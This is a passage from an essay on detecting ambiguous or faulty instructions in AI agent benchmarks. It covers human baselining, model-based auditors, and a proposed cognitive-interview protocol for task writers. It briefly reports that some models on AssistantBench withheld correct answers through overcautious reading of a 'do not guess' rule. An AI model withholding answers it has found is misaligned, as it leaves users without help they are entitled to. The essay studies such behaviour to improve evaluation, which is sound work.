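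| Kwa and colleagues | Outside professionals; staff for short questions | Generally the same as the agents' | No procedure on METR's methods page | Recordings; 50 watched for use of time | Left out of task lengths; short questions dropped after two failures |
| METR, August 2025 | Researchers, who read the issues | Issue text plus a revised prompt | None for the agent | Researchers' own judgement | 15 solutions reviewed by hand |
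| Burnell and colleagues (proposal) | Large sample of adults | Same as the AI system's | Same conditions as the AI system | None proposed | Count towards the human scores |
| McCaslin and colleagues (reporting standard) | Often experts | Report any differences | Not on the checklist | Not on the checklist | Report scores and any problems |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Two non-authors per task | Deliberately vague, as for the agents | Yes, to a simulated customer | Transcripts and reflections | Reported in full |
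| Zhuge and colleagues | Three authors, as graders | Deliberately minimal | Discussed basic standards first | Written account afterwards | Debated to a consensus |

Several of these teams already do parts of a pretest. METR has outside readers and recordings, AppSci-Bench has transcripts of people's questions, and the graders in *Agent-as-a-Judge* explained their readings. None of these accounts describes the full sequence of learning how outsiders understood a task, comparing that with the reading used for scoring, rewriting the instruction and trying it on new people.

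### What a successful baseline can certify

Kwa and colleagues report that people completed every task in METR's suite at least once, and conclude that all the tasks were possible with the instructions provided. The standard in Anthropic's guide is slightly higher, because two experts must each be able to pass the task.

Such a rule is worth having because a success shows that the files are in place, the tools work and the grader accepts at least one solution that a person can reach. The rule would probably have excluded pylint-4551, because hardly anyone would guess the name `get_annotation`. But the person has to be an outsider, since an employee who has heard colleagues discuss a task may supply the missing detail without noticing. Many of METR's successful attempts came from its own staff or did not follow the usual baseline rules, which is why METR keeps them out of the human times.

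Success does not show that an instruction has only one reading. Take an ambiguous task on which 30% of people pick the scored reading (q = 0.3) and 90% of those can do the work (c = 0.9). Each attempt then has a 27% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n people passes is

1 − (1 − cq)^n

which comes to 61% for three people, 79% for five and 96% for ten. In a pretest, each extra interview makes it more likely that a fault will come to light. Under a rule that asks for one success, each extra attempt makes it more likely that the faulty task will be approved.

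Requiring everyone to pass is stricter, but success by a few people is still weak evidence. If two people try a task and both succeed, the true pass rate could be as low as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a task that a fifth of competent readers would fail, an evaluator would need 14 successes in a row.

METR's own suite shows that tasks with unclear instructions can pass human baselining. In November 2025, METR left seven problematic tasks out of an estimate, even though a person had completed every task in the suite they came from. METR suspected that some of the suite's tasks had ambiguous specifications. The tasks with misleading score thresholds also passed baselining. A baseliner who aims for 90 and happens to score 93 will pass without discovering that exactly 90 would have failed.

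A failed baseline is weak evidence by itself that the instructions were unclear, since most of METR's failed baselines may well reflect a lack of time, skill or patience. The submitted work can help separate these causes, while a pass rate or mean time cannot. If several people submit the same rejected answer, they probably share a reading of the instructions that the grader does not accept. If their answers have nothing in common, the task is more likely to be hard.

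### Why evaluators work this way

Cost is the main reason. In a reply to the HCAST contributor, a co-author of METR's paper says that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, plus additional money to pay task writers and build the necessary software. If nearly all of the baselining money went on the longer tasks, each successful baseline cost more than $500. The co-author adds that METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Interviewing every baseliner would have meant even fewer tasks or fewer attempts at each.

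Kwa and colleagues keep most of the tasks private so that they do not end up in a model's training data, and each outside tester is another person who could leak one. The HCAST contributor points out that METR could not have reliably known whether a task writer had reused the same ideas elsewhere.

Suitable experts are also scarce, and anyone who discusses a task's meaning in a pretest interview can no longer provide a valid baseline time for it. In the sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the pilot test uses three of the 18 available experts. For chemical and biological tests, the law may further limit who can take part. In another of their sample texts, a developer skips the human baseline because export controls would limit it to certain US residents and require 6 to 12 months of approvals.

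Some features of a pretest would also spoil the measurement of how long a task takes. An interviewer's interruptions change the time, and even thinking aloud without interruptions tends to slow people down.

These reasons justify keeping interviews out of the scored attempts, but they are weaker reasons for not examining failures that METR has already paid for and recorded. People read the instructions and choose an approach near the beginning, so reviewers could watch just the first ten minutes of each failed attempt, which would take about 45 hours for all 272. Watching them in full would take over 1,200 hours if each lasted about four and a half hours, the average for the longer attempts.

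## Using AI models to find faulty instructions

Reviewing human baselines takes skilled people many hours, but a language model can read a task's instructions, files and grader for about a dollar or less. A developer can have a model check every task in a benchmark before anyone attempts it. In 2026 two research groups built auditors that use models this way and compared the results with faults that people had found or confirmed. A third group tested how well people and models spot gaps in a specification when they cannot see the intended solution.

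### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

Wang and colleagues' auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit, runs in Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7. First, an agent downloads the benchmark and writes a program that lists every task, with the text of its instruction and the locations of its tests, reference solution and any other files. A second agent then audits each task in a fresh session, so that its verdict on one task cannot influence the next.

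The auditor has two modes. In static mode it reads only the task definition, including the tests and the reference solution, so a developer can use it as soon as a task exists. In trajectory mode it also reads records of agents' attempts and their test results, so it requires some trial runs first.

For each fault, the auditor names the category (instruction, environment or evaluation), cites the file that shows the fault, explains how it could affect results and suggests a repair. It also rates the severity by imagining that five experienced developers receive the instruction without the tests:

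- 0 (none): most would know what to do, although they might find the work hard.
- 1 (minor): a competent developer could fill the gap with some effort, but some would choose another reasonable reading and fail.
- 2 (major): expertise could not supply the missing information, or the tests check something else.

A vague instruction gets a 0 if everyone in the field would interpret it the same way. The rating is only a prediction of how readers would interpret the instruction, because the model simulates the five developers whom a pretest would recruit.

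One major fault is in a Terminal-Bench 2 task to run Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. The agent must let outside programs send keystrokes to QEMU, which it can do in several ways. The test checks only for a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path that isn't in the instruction. The benchmark's maintainers independently fixed this fault.

The auditor's prompt includes examples of typical faults, and one of them matches the fault in pylint-4551, where the tests import helper functions by name but the task describes only the feature. The auditor's success on that task is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a checklist, but weaker evidence that it would detect a kind of fault that the prompt doesn't describe.

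### A quarter of tasks flagged

Wang and colleagues ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was lowest in maths (13%) and coding (14%), and highest in medicine and AI safety (both about 42%). In maths and science, where graders usually look for one short answer, about two thirds of the faults were in the instruction. In AI safety and information retrieval, more than half were in the evaluation.

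The overall figure depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. The auditor flagged almost every task it checked in a few of them, including 195 of 200 in the medical benchmark ClinBench. A rate that high suggests that the auditor counted a single flaw, perhaps in a shared grader, once for every task.

### How often the auditor is right, and what it misses

People checked 56 of the major findings, all from 12 widely used benchmarks, and judged 73% exactly right and 91% at least partly right. The 95% confidence interval for the 73% is about 60% to 83%. If 73% of all major findings were right, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault instead of 26%. The share could be higher than 19%, because a task with several findings needs only one of them to be right. People also checked 30 minor findings and judged 63% exactly right.

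To see what the auditor misses, Wang and colleagues used a set of repairs that the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had proposed without seeing the auditor's findings. They identified 21 separate faults from these repairs. In trajectory mode, using the older Claude Opus 4.6, the auditor found 14 of the faults exactly (66.7%) and another three partly. The maintainers had not actually repaired one of the 14, and excluding it makes the result 13 of 20.

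The auditor did best on instructions, where it found nine of the ten faults. In the one it missed, the instruction does not forbid changing the database file, but the grader fails agents that change it. Agents in AM-Bench also rarely asked about missing constraints.

These results come from trajectory mode, in which the auditor can read agents' attempts. In the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, an average of only 53% of the major issues found in trajectory mode were also rated major in static mode (range 29% to 63%). An audit done before any runs would therefore miss or underrate about half of the major issues that the same auditor reports afterwards. On most benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged at least as many tasks that agents had passed as static mode did, which suggests that it did not find more issues mainly by attributing agents' failures to the task.

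Static mode does worse in a comparison with OpenAI's 2026 audits. In SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers had confirmed 82 faulty tasks, it flagged 21 of the 500 tasks for major faults and another 36 for minor ones. Even if all 57 were among OpenAI's 82, static mode would have found only 70% of the faulty tasks and given a major rating to only a quarter. In SWE-Bench Pro, it flagged 85 tasks for major faults, while OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken in one review and 249 in another. Some of the difference may come from OpenAI's stricter standards, but a developer should not assume that an unflagged task is sound.

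The audit is still cheap enough to be useful. It costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks, whereas METR spent more than $500 on each successful human baseline.

### BenchGuard's single prompt

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe a simpler auditor named BenchGuard. It sends a model one prompt per task, containing the instruction, the reference program, the grading script and details of the environment. The prompt takes the model through six steps:

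1. Work out what the instruction asks for.
2. Check that the reference program does it.
3. Check that the grading script measures it.
4. Look for gaps in the instruction.
5. Look for problems in the environment.
6. Merge duplicate findings and write the report.

In the fourth step, the model has to ignore anything an agent could discover by looking at the files, such as a column name, and report only choices the files don't settle, such as which statistical threshold to apply. This rule is a practical way to decide what a reader can reasonably infer.

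Tu and colleagues first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed in several rounds. The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 faults. In one task, the instruction names one data file but the reference program opens another. In another, the instruction specifies drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checks for their ordinary names. Because all 12 faults came from BenchGuard's own audits, they cannot show what BenchGuard misses.

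BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Independent experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, correcting 24 separate issues, of which 21 were in the instructions. Wang and colleagues later ran Auto Benchmark Audit on both benchmarks with the same model:

| Known faults | Auditor | Exact matches | Exact or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIXBench (24) | BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 |
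| BIXBench (24) | BenchGuard, five models together | 20 | 23 |
| BIXBench (24) | Auto Benchmark Audit, Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard, five models together | 11 | 12 |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | Auto Benchmark Audit, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |

The exact counts are less reliable than they look because a language model matched the findings to the issues. When Tu and colleagues used two other models as judges, the five-model total on BIXBench fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other.

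Running all five models on 50 tasks cost less than $15 but produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Of these, 272 matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted through all 272 in under an hour and considered 24 of them strong. Those 24 described possible faults in five tasks. In one of the five, the reference program drops two samples from the data, which the instruction doesn't mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not corrected it.

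The experts also made at least one change that was probably unnecessary. They told agents to report a number as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader already accepted both.

### Scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated published scores after removing the tasks flagged in trajectory mode. The average score rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. Among the top systems on SWE-bench Verified, removing only the tasks with major faults added about five points, while removing all tasks with major or minor faults added 11 to 13. The top three systems kept their places, but one of the others rose eight places and another fell eight.

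Removing any group of hard tasks raises the average, whether or not the tasks are faulty, so these increases do not show how much the faults had lowered the scores. The minor faults are a particular problem because, by definition, a competent developer can overcome them with some work, and a benchmark may be right to test that ability.

Repairing tasks gives a more informative result. After the ScienceAgentBench team repaired faults that BenchGuard had flagged, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 8.2% of the tasks, up from 6.5%. A further-trained version of the model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on a different measure, which suggests that the faulty graders had inflated its score. We would expect only small changes for such weak models.

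### Looking for gaps without the solution

Both auditors can compare the instruction with the grader or a reference solution. In *IdeaAmbig*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models find gaps without either. They collected 660 descriptions of machine-learning methods, each with one detail missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In 163 of them, someone trying to implement or reproduce the method had run into the gap, and the answer was on record. The researchers created the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete description.

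Annotators judged that a gap mattered if two competent implementers could follow the description and build materially different versions, with no evidence of which was intended. One description of a neural network omits a function that the method applies to its attention scores before normalising them, but GPT-5.6 Sol judged the description complete.

Two machine-learning researchers looked for the gaps in 50 of the real cases, with a third settling their disagreements, and scored 52%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 9.6% on all 163 real cases. Researchers and models got credit for finding a gap only if they also assigned it to the right category and subcategory. When Ma and colleagues dropped this requirement, the share of gaps that GPT-5.6 Sol located rose from 16% to 40.5%. The researchers would presumably have scored higher without it too, so experts who read carefully may miss somewhat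 less than half of such gaps.

The test also gives no credit for finding a real gap other than the recorded one. This probably explains only a few of the misses, because a separate review found that 94.5% of the recorded gaps were valid and the only main obstacle in their descriptions.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also unreliable at the simpler task of classifying descriptions as complete or incomplete. It accepted 31% of the incomplete real descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones, so a developer who used it as a filter would keep many faulty instructions and discard many good ones. On a measure that weighs both kinds of error, the human researchers scored 91 out of 100 and the model scored 67.5.

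The model produced a question that would resolve the gap about 81% of the time when it was told where the gap was, compared with 14% when it had to find the gap itself. It would therefore be more useful for drafting a repair than for deciding whether an instruction needs one.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code based on 20 of the altered descriptions. The code ran in 70% of cases but implemented the intended detail in only 30%. When given the missing information, the model implemented the detail in 90% of cases. Code that runs therefore doesn't show that the programmer understood the instruction as its author intended.

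The auditors did better on instruction faults, which fits the earlier argument for reading an instruction beside its grader. But the studies used different models and materials, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from seeing the solution.

### An agent's reasoning as a think-aloud record

Many trajectories include reasoning that the model writes as it works, which resembles a think-aloud protocol. An agent told to sort some records might note that the order could be ascending or descending and then choose ascending. An analyst could then compare that interpretation with the one used for scoring, as they would for a human tester.

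An evaluator can also run the same agent on a task 20 times from a fresh start and count how often it takes each reading, whereas a human tester can read the task for the first time only once. The share of runs in which the agent takes the scored reading is a direct estimate of q, the chance that it picks that reading. The audits of existing benchmarks could not provide this estimate.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents receive conflicting instructions about what to do if they can't find the information. The benchmark requires a blank answer, but the scaffold requires them to return an answer anyway and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models explained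 why they had no answer, and the grader counted this as a wrong answer.

The AssistantBench instructions also tell agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, applied this so strictly that they withheld correct answers because of uncertainty about whether they had enough evidence. From the score alone, this would have looked like a failure to find the information.

In more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction. Many of these failures may be the agent's fault. But if several agents break the same instruction in the same way, an evaluator should check whether the instruction can reasonably be read another way.

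Agents' finished work can help an auditor too. In a second round of tests, Tu and colleagues gave BenchGuard the program an agent had written and told it to treat the program as evidence of "one plausible interpretation of the task". On ScienceAgentBench, this raised the number of faults GPT-5.4 found from seven to 10 out of 12. On BIXBench, where the auditor got only short summaries of agents' work, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 11 exact matches to 16, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to eight. No model had previously matched the ambiguity in the term "KEGG enrichment" exactly. The term can refer to two different statistical methods, and the ambiguity became easier to identify when a summary showed which one an agent had used.

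The comparison with thinking aloud is limited because Ericsson and Simon's theory of why people can report what is in working memory does not carry over to language models. A model's visible reasoning may leave out whatever determined its choice. For example, a model that always sorts in ascending order could write a sensible justification that played no part in the decision.

Ma and colleagues' results hint at this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether a real description was complete in 67.5% of cases, but it gave both a correct judgment and a fully satisfactory explanation in only 1.5%. Its explanations were often poor, though the results do not show whether they reflect how it reached its judgments.

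An evaluator can test an explanation of a failure by changing the instruction. If the agent's reasoning suggests that it failed because the sort order was unclear, the evaluator can state the order and run the agent again. If the pass rate does not improve, something else caused the failure.

An agent's reasoning can also be silent about a misreading, as a person's can, so its output may be the only clue.

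Finally, models and people may be confused by different things. This matters for deciding whether an instruction is unfair, which depends on how competent readers would understand it, but not for estimating how often a particular model takes the scored reading. For example, in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, people spotted the rule about negation that the models missed. A transcript can show that a model misread an instruction, but a person who knows the field still has to decide whether the reading was reasonable.

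### Simulated survey respondents

Survey researchers are trying language models as substitutes for the people in a pretest. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, a 2026 study of a questionnaire about disaster preparation, used language models in place of a pilot test. The researchers tested seven methods of predicting how 189 people would answer 16 questions from their demographic details alone, and measured how close the predictions came to the real answers. They intended the simulated answers to guide the survey's design and kept them out of the final data.

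Accurate predictions would help a researcher check whether a question produces varied answers or whether enough people will fall into each group, but not whether respondents understood the question. A model could correctly predict the two mothers' answers of four and three, and the researcher would still not know that they had counted their sons differently.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) distinguishes cognitive pretesting, which examines how people understand and answer individual questions, from instrument-level pretesting, which helps researchers decide which questions to include. According to the paper, most evaluations of simulated respondents use old questions, often with results that were already public when the model was trained. A model may do well on these without being able to assess a new draft. The paper reports that there has been little evidence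 from questions nobody had asked before, and its preregistered study was designed to provide some.

The most relevant measure for agent tasks would be how well a model's results agree with those of cognitive interviews. A researcher could give the same draft questions to a model and to human respondents, then compare the misreadings each revealed. Studies that compare only answers cannot show whether a model finds the same misreadings, even if it predicts the answers accurately.

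### When the auditor shares the agent's reading

AI auditors may miss the same ambiguities as the agents. Models from one company have similar training, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If they all take "sort the records" to mean ascending order, an auditor may not flag the instruction as ambiguous.

The BIXBench results give this objection some support. All five of BenchGuard's models missed an unclear definition of "frequency ratio", although they came from three companies. Each model exactly matched 33% to 54% of the 24 issues. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed only about one issue in common, but they missed the same four. Shared training could explain this, but so could some issues being hard for any reader to find.

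Of the 20 issues that the five models matched between them, five were each found by only one model. Only GPT-5.4 reported that BIXBench's model-based graders favoured one method over equally valid ones. Using models from several companies therefore catches more faults, though it doesn't remove the blind spots they share.

Access to the grader also weakens the objection. An auditor that assumes ascending order will notice a conflict when it sees that the test requires descending order. But seeing the solution can also hide ambiguity, because an instruction may look clear after the auditor has seen the answer. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their auditor to report a gap "even if the reference solution makes the intended interpretation obvious". They did not test how well this warning works.

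The best reply is to compare the auditor with people who worked independently. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers chose their repairs without seeing the auditor's findings. Of the faults they repaired, the auditor identified two thirds exactly, so it clearly can find problems that matter to people. The auditor and the maintainers may still share blind spots, since a fault that both overlooked would not be among the repairs.

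A reading shared by every model would be easier to notice if it were wrong, because all the models would fail the task and a maintainer would probably look into it. If they all take the scored reading, nobody has a reason to investigate. The ambiguity then doesn't affect the models' scores, but human baseliners who choose another reasonable reading will fail, which makes the models look better by comparison.

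The risk is greatest when one model writes the instruction, the reference solution and the tests, and a related model audits them, because no person ever reads the instruction. A developer could estimate how many faults both models miss by asking people to attempt a random sample of the tasks that the auditor approved.

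## A cognitive interview protocol for agent tasks

An evaluator can ask skilled people how they understand an instruction before any model attempts the task. Survey researchers do this routinely, but no published study seems to have used cognitive interviews or think-aloud sessions to look for faulty wording in agent tasks. Several benchmark teams use parts of the method, and researchers who study manuals and programming courses have tested other parts.

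### The closest existing practice

METR's *Quality Assurance* comes closest to a cognitive interview protocol for agent tasks. It gives rules for outsiders who write tasks for METR's bounty programme, which is now paused. Normally, a skilled person other than the author has to attempt the whole task, knowing nothing about its intention beyond the prompt. For tasks that take too long, METR allows an "expedited" check, in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the files and tools, notes anything confusing or missing, and briefly describes an approach. If the tester misreads the instructions, the author should consider changing the task.

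METR's procedure covers most of a cognitive interview, but it doesn't require anyone to compare the tester's understanding with what the grader checks. A tester who takes "sort the records" to mean ascending order will find nothing confusing, and their approach may be "load the file, sort it, save it", which fits every reading. METR also waives the full run for tasks that have been used before, such as a homework assignment the author once did, on the grounds that the author already knows whether the instructions were clear. But an author who took the course may be a poor judge of whether they are clear to someone who didn't.

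Some teams have people commit to their own interpretation or answer before they see the official one. *TerminalWorld* (2026) turned recordings of people working at a command line into agent tasks. To check 150 of these tasks, three annotators read each recording and summarized the person's goal in one sentence before seeing the task's instruction, solution and grader. By majority vote, they judged that 136 tasks (90.7%) kept the original purpose. This check shows whether a task matches its source, but not whether a newcomer would understand the instruction.

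For *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting life-science material, a second expert answers each question without seeing the first expert's answer. The team keeps a question only if the answers agree or the experts later reach a consensus. The experts also write detailed justifications, which might show whether a disagreement came from the wording or the science.

*SLBench* (2026), which tests how agents follow rules in written skill files, had three people rate each case's ambiguity. The average rating was 2.0 out of 5, and no case reached the threshold for ambiguity. Such ratings can miss a serious fault, because two people who read "sort the records" in opposite ways may both rate it perfectly clear.

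AI researchers have also used interviews for other purposes. Mitts (2025), in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, describes eight one-hour interviews with people who answered video questions from an AI benchmark and explained their reasoning. Mitts wanted to know which mental skills the questions require and did not look for faulty wording. *Show me the evidence* (2026) used think-aloud sessions to pretest a fact-checking task for human participants. The first three sessions showed that people read the evidence but ignored the AI system's verdicts, so the researchers changed the task and its instructions. Two more sessions suggested that the change had worked. The instructions were for people, but it is encouraging that five sessions were enough to find a problem and check the fix.

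### Evidence from manuals and programming courses

*Reading aloud and the delay of feedback* compares three ways of collecting readers' reactions to public information. Thinking aloud gave better feedback on comprehension problems than a software tool or the plus-minus method, in which readers mark passages they like or dislike. Delaying the feedback seemed to reduce the number of problems found, so an interviewer should collect comments during the first reading.

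Transcripts of these sessions can also teach writers to anticipate readers' problems. Schriver (1994), in *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?*, had 43 students predict where readers would struggle with ten badly written computing lessons. After each prediction, the students read a transcript of someone thinking aloud while trying to understand the lesson. After this training, they correctly predicted 62% more problems in unfamiliar science articles than before. Another 74 students, who practised with role play and comments from classmates, did not improve.

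The trained students went from noticing 0.84 omissions per article to 3.76, while the other group went from 0.65 to 0.96. Underspecified instructions also leave out things the reader needs, so the first interviews on a benchmark might help its authors write the remaining tasks.

Programming teachers have gone further by checking students' understanding automatically. In *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension*, Wrenn and Krishnamurthi (2019) point out that students who misunderstand a problem may make the same mistake in both their program and their tests, so the program passes those tests. Their tool, Examplar, has students write examples of inputs and expected outputs, then checks them against a hidden correct solution. A student who writes that the median of 1, 2 and 6 is 3 has probably confused the median with the mean.

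Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2022), in *Making Hay from Wheats*, analysed examples that had failed this check in two assignments. They found 28 potential misunderstandings. The course staff had predicted only three of these, along with nine others that did not appear in the sample. Many of the misunderstandings were probably the students' fault, and professionals would make fewer. Still, the staff had refined their predictions over several years, so predicting how readers will misunderstand a task seems a poor substitute for asking them.

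One assignment in the same course had nearly the same gap as "sort the records". It asked students to sort search results by relevance but didn't specify the order of equally relevant results. *Reading Between the Lines* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2021) quotes a student who asked whether there was "a secondary characteristic of the tweets that we should be sorting by". There wasn't, and any order was acceptable for tied results. If the grader had required a second sort key, the student would have seen the same instruction.

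### The steps of the protocol

The following protocol combines this evidence with the survey research, and nobody has tested it. It needs a checker who can see the grader, an interviewer who cannot, and three readers who have the skills for the task but did not help write it.

1. The checker lists everything the grader requires and prepares a small input that brings those requirements into play.
2. Each reader gets the instruction, files and tools without the grader, and thinks aloud during the first reading.
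3. The reader restates the goal, lists what a passing result must contain, works out the result for the small input and sketches a solution.
4. The interviewer asks neutral questions about anything that remains vague.
5. The checker compares each reader's list and result with the grader and codes every mismatch.
6. The author revises the instruction or the grader, and new readers test the revised version.
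7. The team freezes the task before scoring any model.

The interviewer should not know the scored reading, to avoid suggesting it to the readers.

The small input resembles a vignette, a short invented case that survey researchers use to test instructions. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe one about Maria, who lives with the Smiths as their housekeeper during the week and spends weekends with her own family. Under the census rules she counts as part of the Smiths' household, but only 36% of people said so. Many of the others might have said they understood the rules.

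A reader's list can be too vague to compare with the grader. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (2024) describes how Examplar handles a similar problem by running students' examples against deliberately wrong programs. If a wrong program passes every example, the student may not fully understand the problem. The checker could similarly test a reader's list against a few wrong results. If the list requires only that the rows be "in order", a file sorted in the wrong direction would satisfy it, and the interviewer should ask for more detail.

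Freezing the task prevents unreviewed changes. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed the draft tasks and scoring criteria, checking among other things whether the goal was clear and the inputs were sufficient. The team later adapted tasks and criteria without another human review. Any such edit could introduce a fault the experts never saw. If the evaluator finds a fault after scoring begins, they can repair it in a new version, test that version on new readers and rerun every model.

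### A worked example: "sort the records"

Suppose that an agent receives a file of payments and this instruction:

> Sort the records in `payments.csv` by amount and save the result as `sorted.csv`.

The grader requires the largest amount first. If two amounts are equal, the payment with the earlier date must come first. The header row must stay at the top.

The checker prepares an input with four payments, two of them for the same amount:

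| ID | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 March | 40 |
| P2 | 1 March | 75 |
| P3 | 2 March | 40 |
| P4 | 4 March | 10 |

The grader would accept only the order P2, P3, P1, P4. Three programmers might respond to the interviewer's probes like this:

| Probe | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is this task asking for, in your own words?" | "Put the payments in order of size." | "List the payments with the biggest at the top." | "Sort the file by the amount column." |
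| "What must be true of the finished file?" | "Every row is there, smallest first, under the header." | "Same rows and header, largest first." | "The header, then the rows in ascending order." |
| "What would you hand in for these four payments?" | P4, P1, P3, P2 | P2, P1, P3, P4 | P4, P1, P3, P2 |
| "How did you decide where each row goes?" | "By amount. I left the two 40s as they were." | "By amount. The 40s could go either way." | "By amount. I didn't notice that two were equal." |

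All three would fail the task, though none sounds confused. The paraphrases of A and C would not have revealed the problem either, because they fit both directions.

The checker codes two faults. The direction is ambiguous, since competent readers chose different directions. The rule for equal amounts is underspecified, because no reader mentioned the date and nothing in the instruction suggests it. All three readers kept the header without being told to, so that requirement needs no change.

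The author has to decide whether the rule about dates matters. If the task is meant to test whether an agent can sort a file, the grader could accept equal amounts in any order. If the rule belongs to the job, the instruction has to include it:

> Sort the records in `payments.csv` by amount, largest first. If two amounts are equal, put the earlier date first. Save the result as `sorted.csv`.

Three new readers then try the revised version, and all give the accepted order. One asks what to do if the amount and date are both equal. The checker finds that the grader accepts either order in that case, so the gap is harmless and the author freezes the task.

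### What differs from a survey interview

A survey question takes seconds to answer, while an agent task can take a day. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong cite an estimate that a cognitive interview takes two to three times as long as the survey, and they advise against going over 90 minutes. At that rate, an interview about an eight-hour task would last 16 to 24 hours. The protocol therefore covers only how readers understand the task and plan the work.

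Some faults appear only when someone does the task. If row 800 of the payments file has no amount, a reader who glances at the first few rows will not wonder where that row belongs. The evaluator therefore still needs a pilot run in which at least one person completes the task and submits the result to the grader. For very long tasks, the tester could start from a partial solution, as METR allows in its expedited check.

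The readers also have to be experts, because a general reader would stumble over terms that any programmer knows. Experts can take part in this kind of interview. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) tested survey questions in think-aloud sessions with nine full-time Google software engineers, and a further set with eight.

A survey researcher can make a question as easy to understand as possible, but a task writer also has to avoid giving away the solution. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience reviewing for Terminal-Bench and recommends describing the end result without explaining how to reach it. The instruction should be complete enough that following it "implies passing the tests". "Largest first" meets this standard because it describes the finished file. Telling the agent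 to sort by date and then by amount with a stable sort, which keeps tied rows in their existing order, would give away a method.

The distinction is harder to draw in a debugging task, where telling the agent what the program should do is fair but naming the faulty function may remove most of the work. The checker can compare readers' solution sketches from before and after a revision. If readers proposed several methods before and all propose the same one afterwards, the new wording may have revealed that method.

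Bercovich also thinks every extra word can introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss. An author who adds a sentence after each interview could end up with a long instruction that mostly tests attention to detail. If the readers' different results would all be acceptable in practice, loosening the grader is often the better fix.

### What the interviews would cost

For a benchmark of 200 tasks, three readers and 45 minutes each make 450 hours. The checker, the interviewer and the second round add to this. Suppose that the checker needs half an hour per task and that 60 tasks need revision and three new readers:

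| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| First round: 200 tasks × 3 readers × 45 minutes | 450 |
| Checker: 200 tasks × 30 minutes | 100 |
| Second round: 60 tasks × 3 readers × 45 minutes | 135 |
| Total without an interviewer | 685 |
| Interviewer present throughout | 585 |
| Total with an interviewer | 1,270 |

The larger total is about half of the 2,529 hours that METR's human baselines took.

An evaluator could save the interviewer's time by putting the probes in a web form, but nobody could then follow up on a vague answer. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe such forms as a complement to live interviews. Automation might also reduce the checker's work. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) argues that automatic coding of transcripts would make large think-aloud studies practical.

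Starting with one reader per task also saves time. If that reader's list does not match the grader, the author can revise the task before the other two readers work on it. With 60 such tasks, this saves 90 hours. An AI audit beforehand would catch some of the faults at much lower cost.

Three readers will not find every ambiguity. If half of all competent readers would misread an instruction, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the three will misread it, but the chance falls to 27% if only one in ten would.

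### Estimating how many faults remain

An evaluator can measure what share of faults the interviews catch by planting some. Suppose the team secretly adds 40 faults to the tasks, and the readers' answers expose 28 of them, or 70%. If the interviews also expose 35 real faults, and real faults are equally easy to find, there were about 35 / 0.7 = 50 real faults, and about 15 remain. With only 40 planted faults, the detection rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%, which puts the number remaining between about 8 and 29. The team has to remove the planted faults before it freezes the tasks.

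The planted faults have to look natural. *AgentPerturb* (2026) damages the material given to agents to test how well they cope, and its rules for doing so could be reused here. A language model leaves out an essential step, replaces the name of an action with a near-synonym that does not work, or buries the correct steps in at least 300 words of irrelevant text. The prompt gives the model the role of the engineer who wrote the notes, so that the result still looks like a working document.

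Even realistic faults may differ from those authors create by accident, just as the Brown course staff mostly predicted the wrong misunderstandings. Restoring real faults that somebody has already fixed would be better. For example, the experts who revised BIXBench corrected 24 issues, and an evaluator could restore the original wording and count how many the readers find.

A different estimate uses the overlap between two independent reviews. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

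Suppose that one team of readers finds 30 faults and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24 faults, or 75%. If it found 75% of all faults, there are 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ faults and m of these are the same, the estimated total N is

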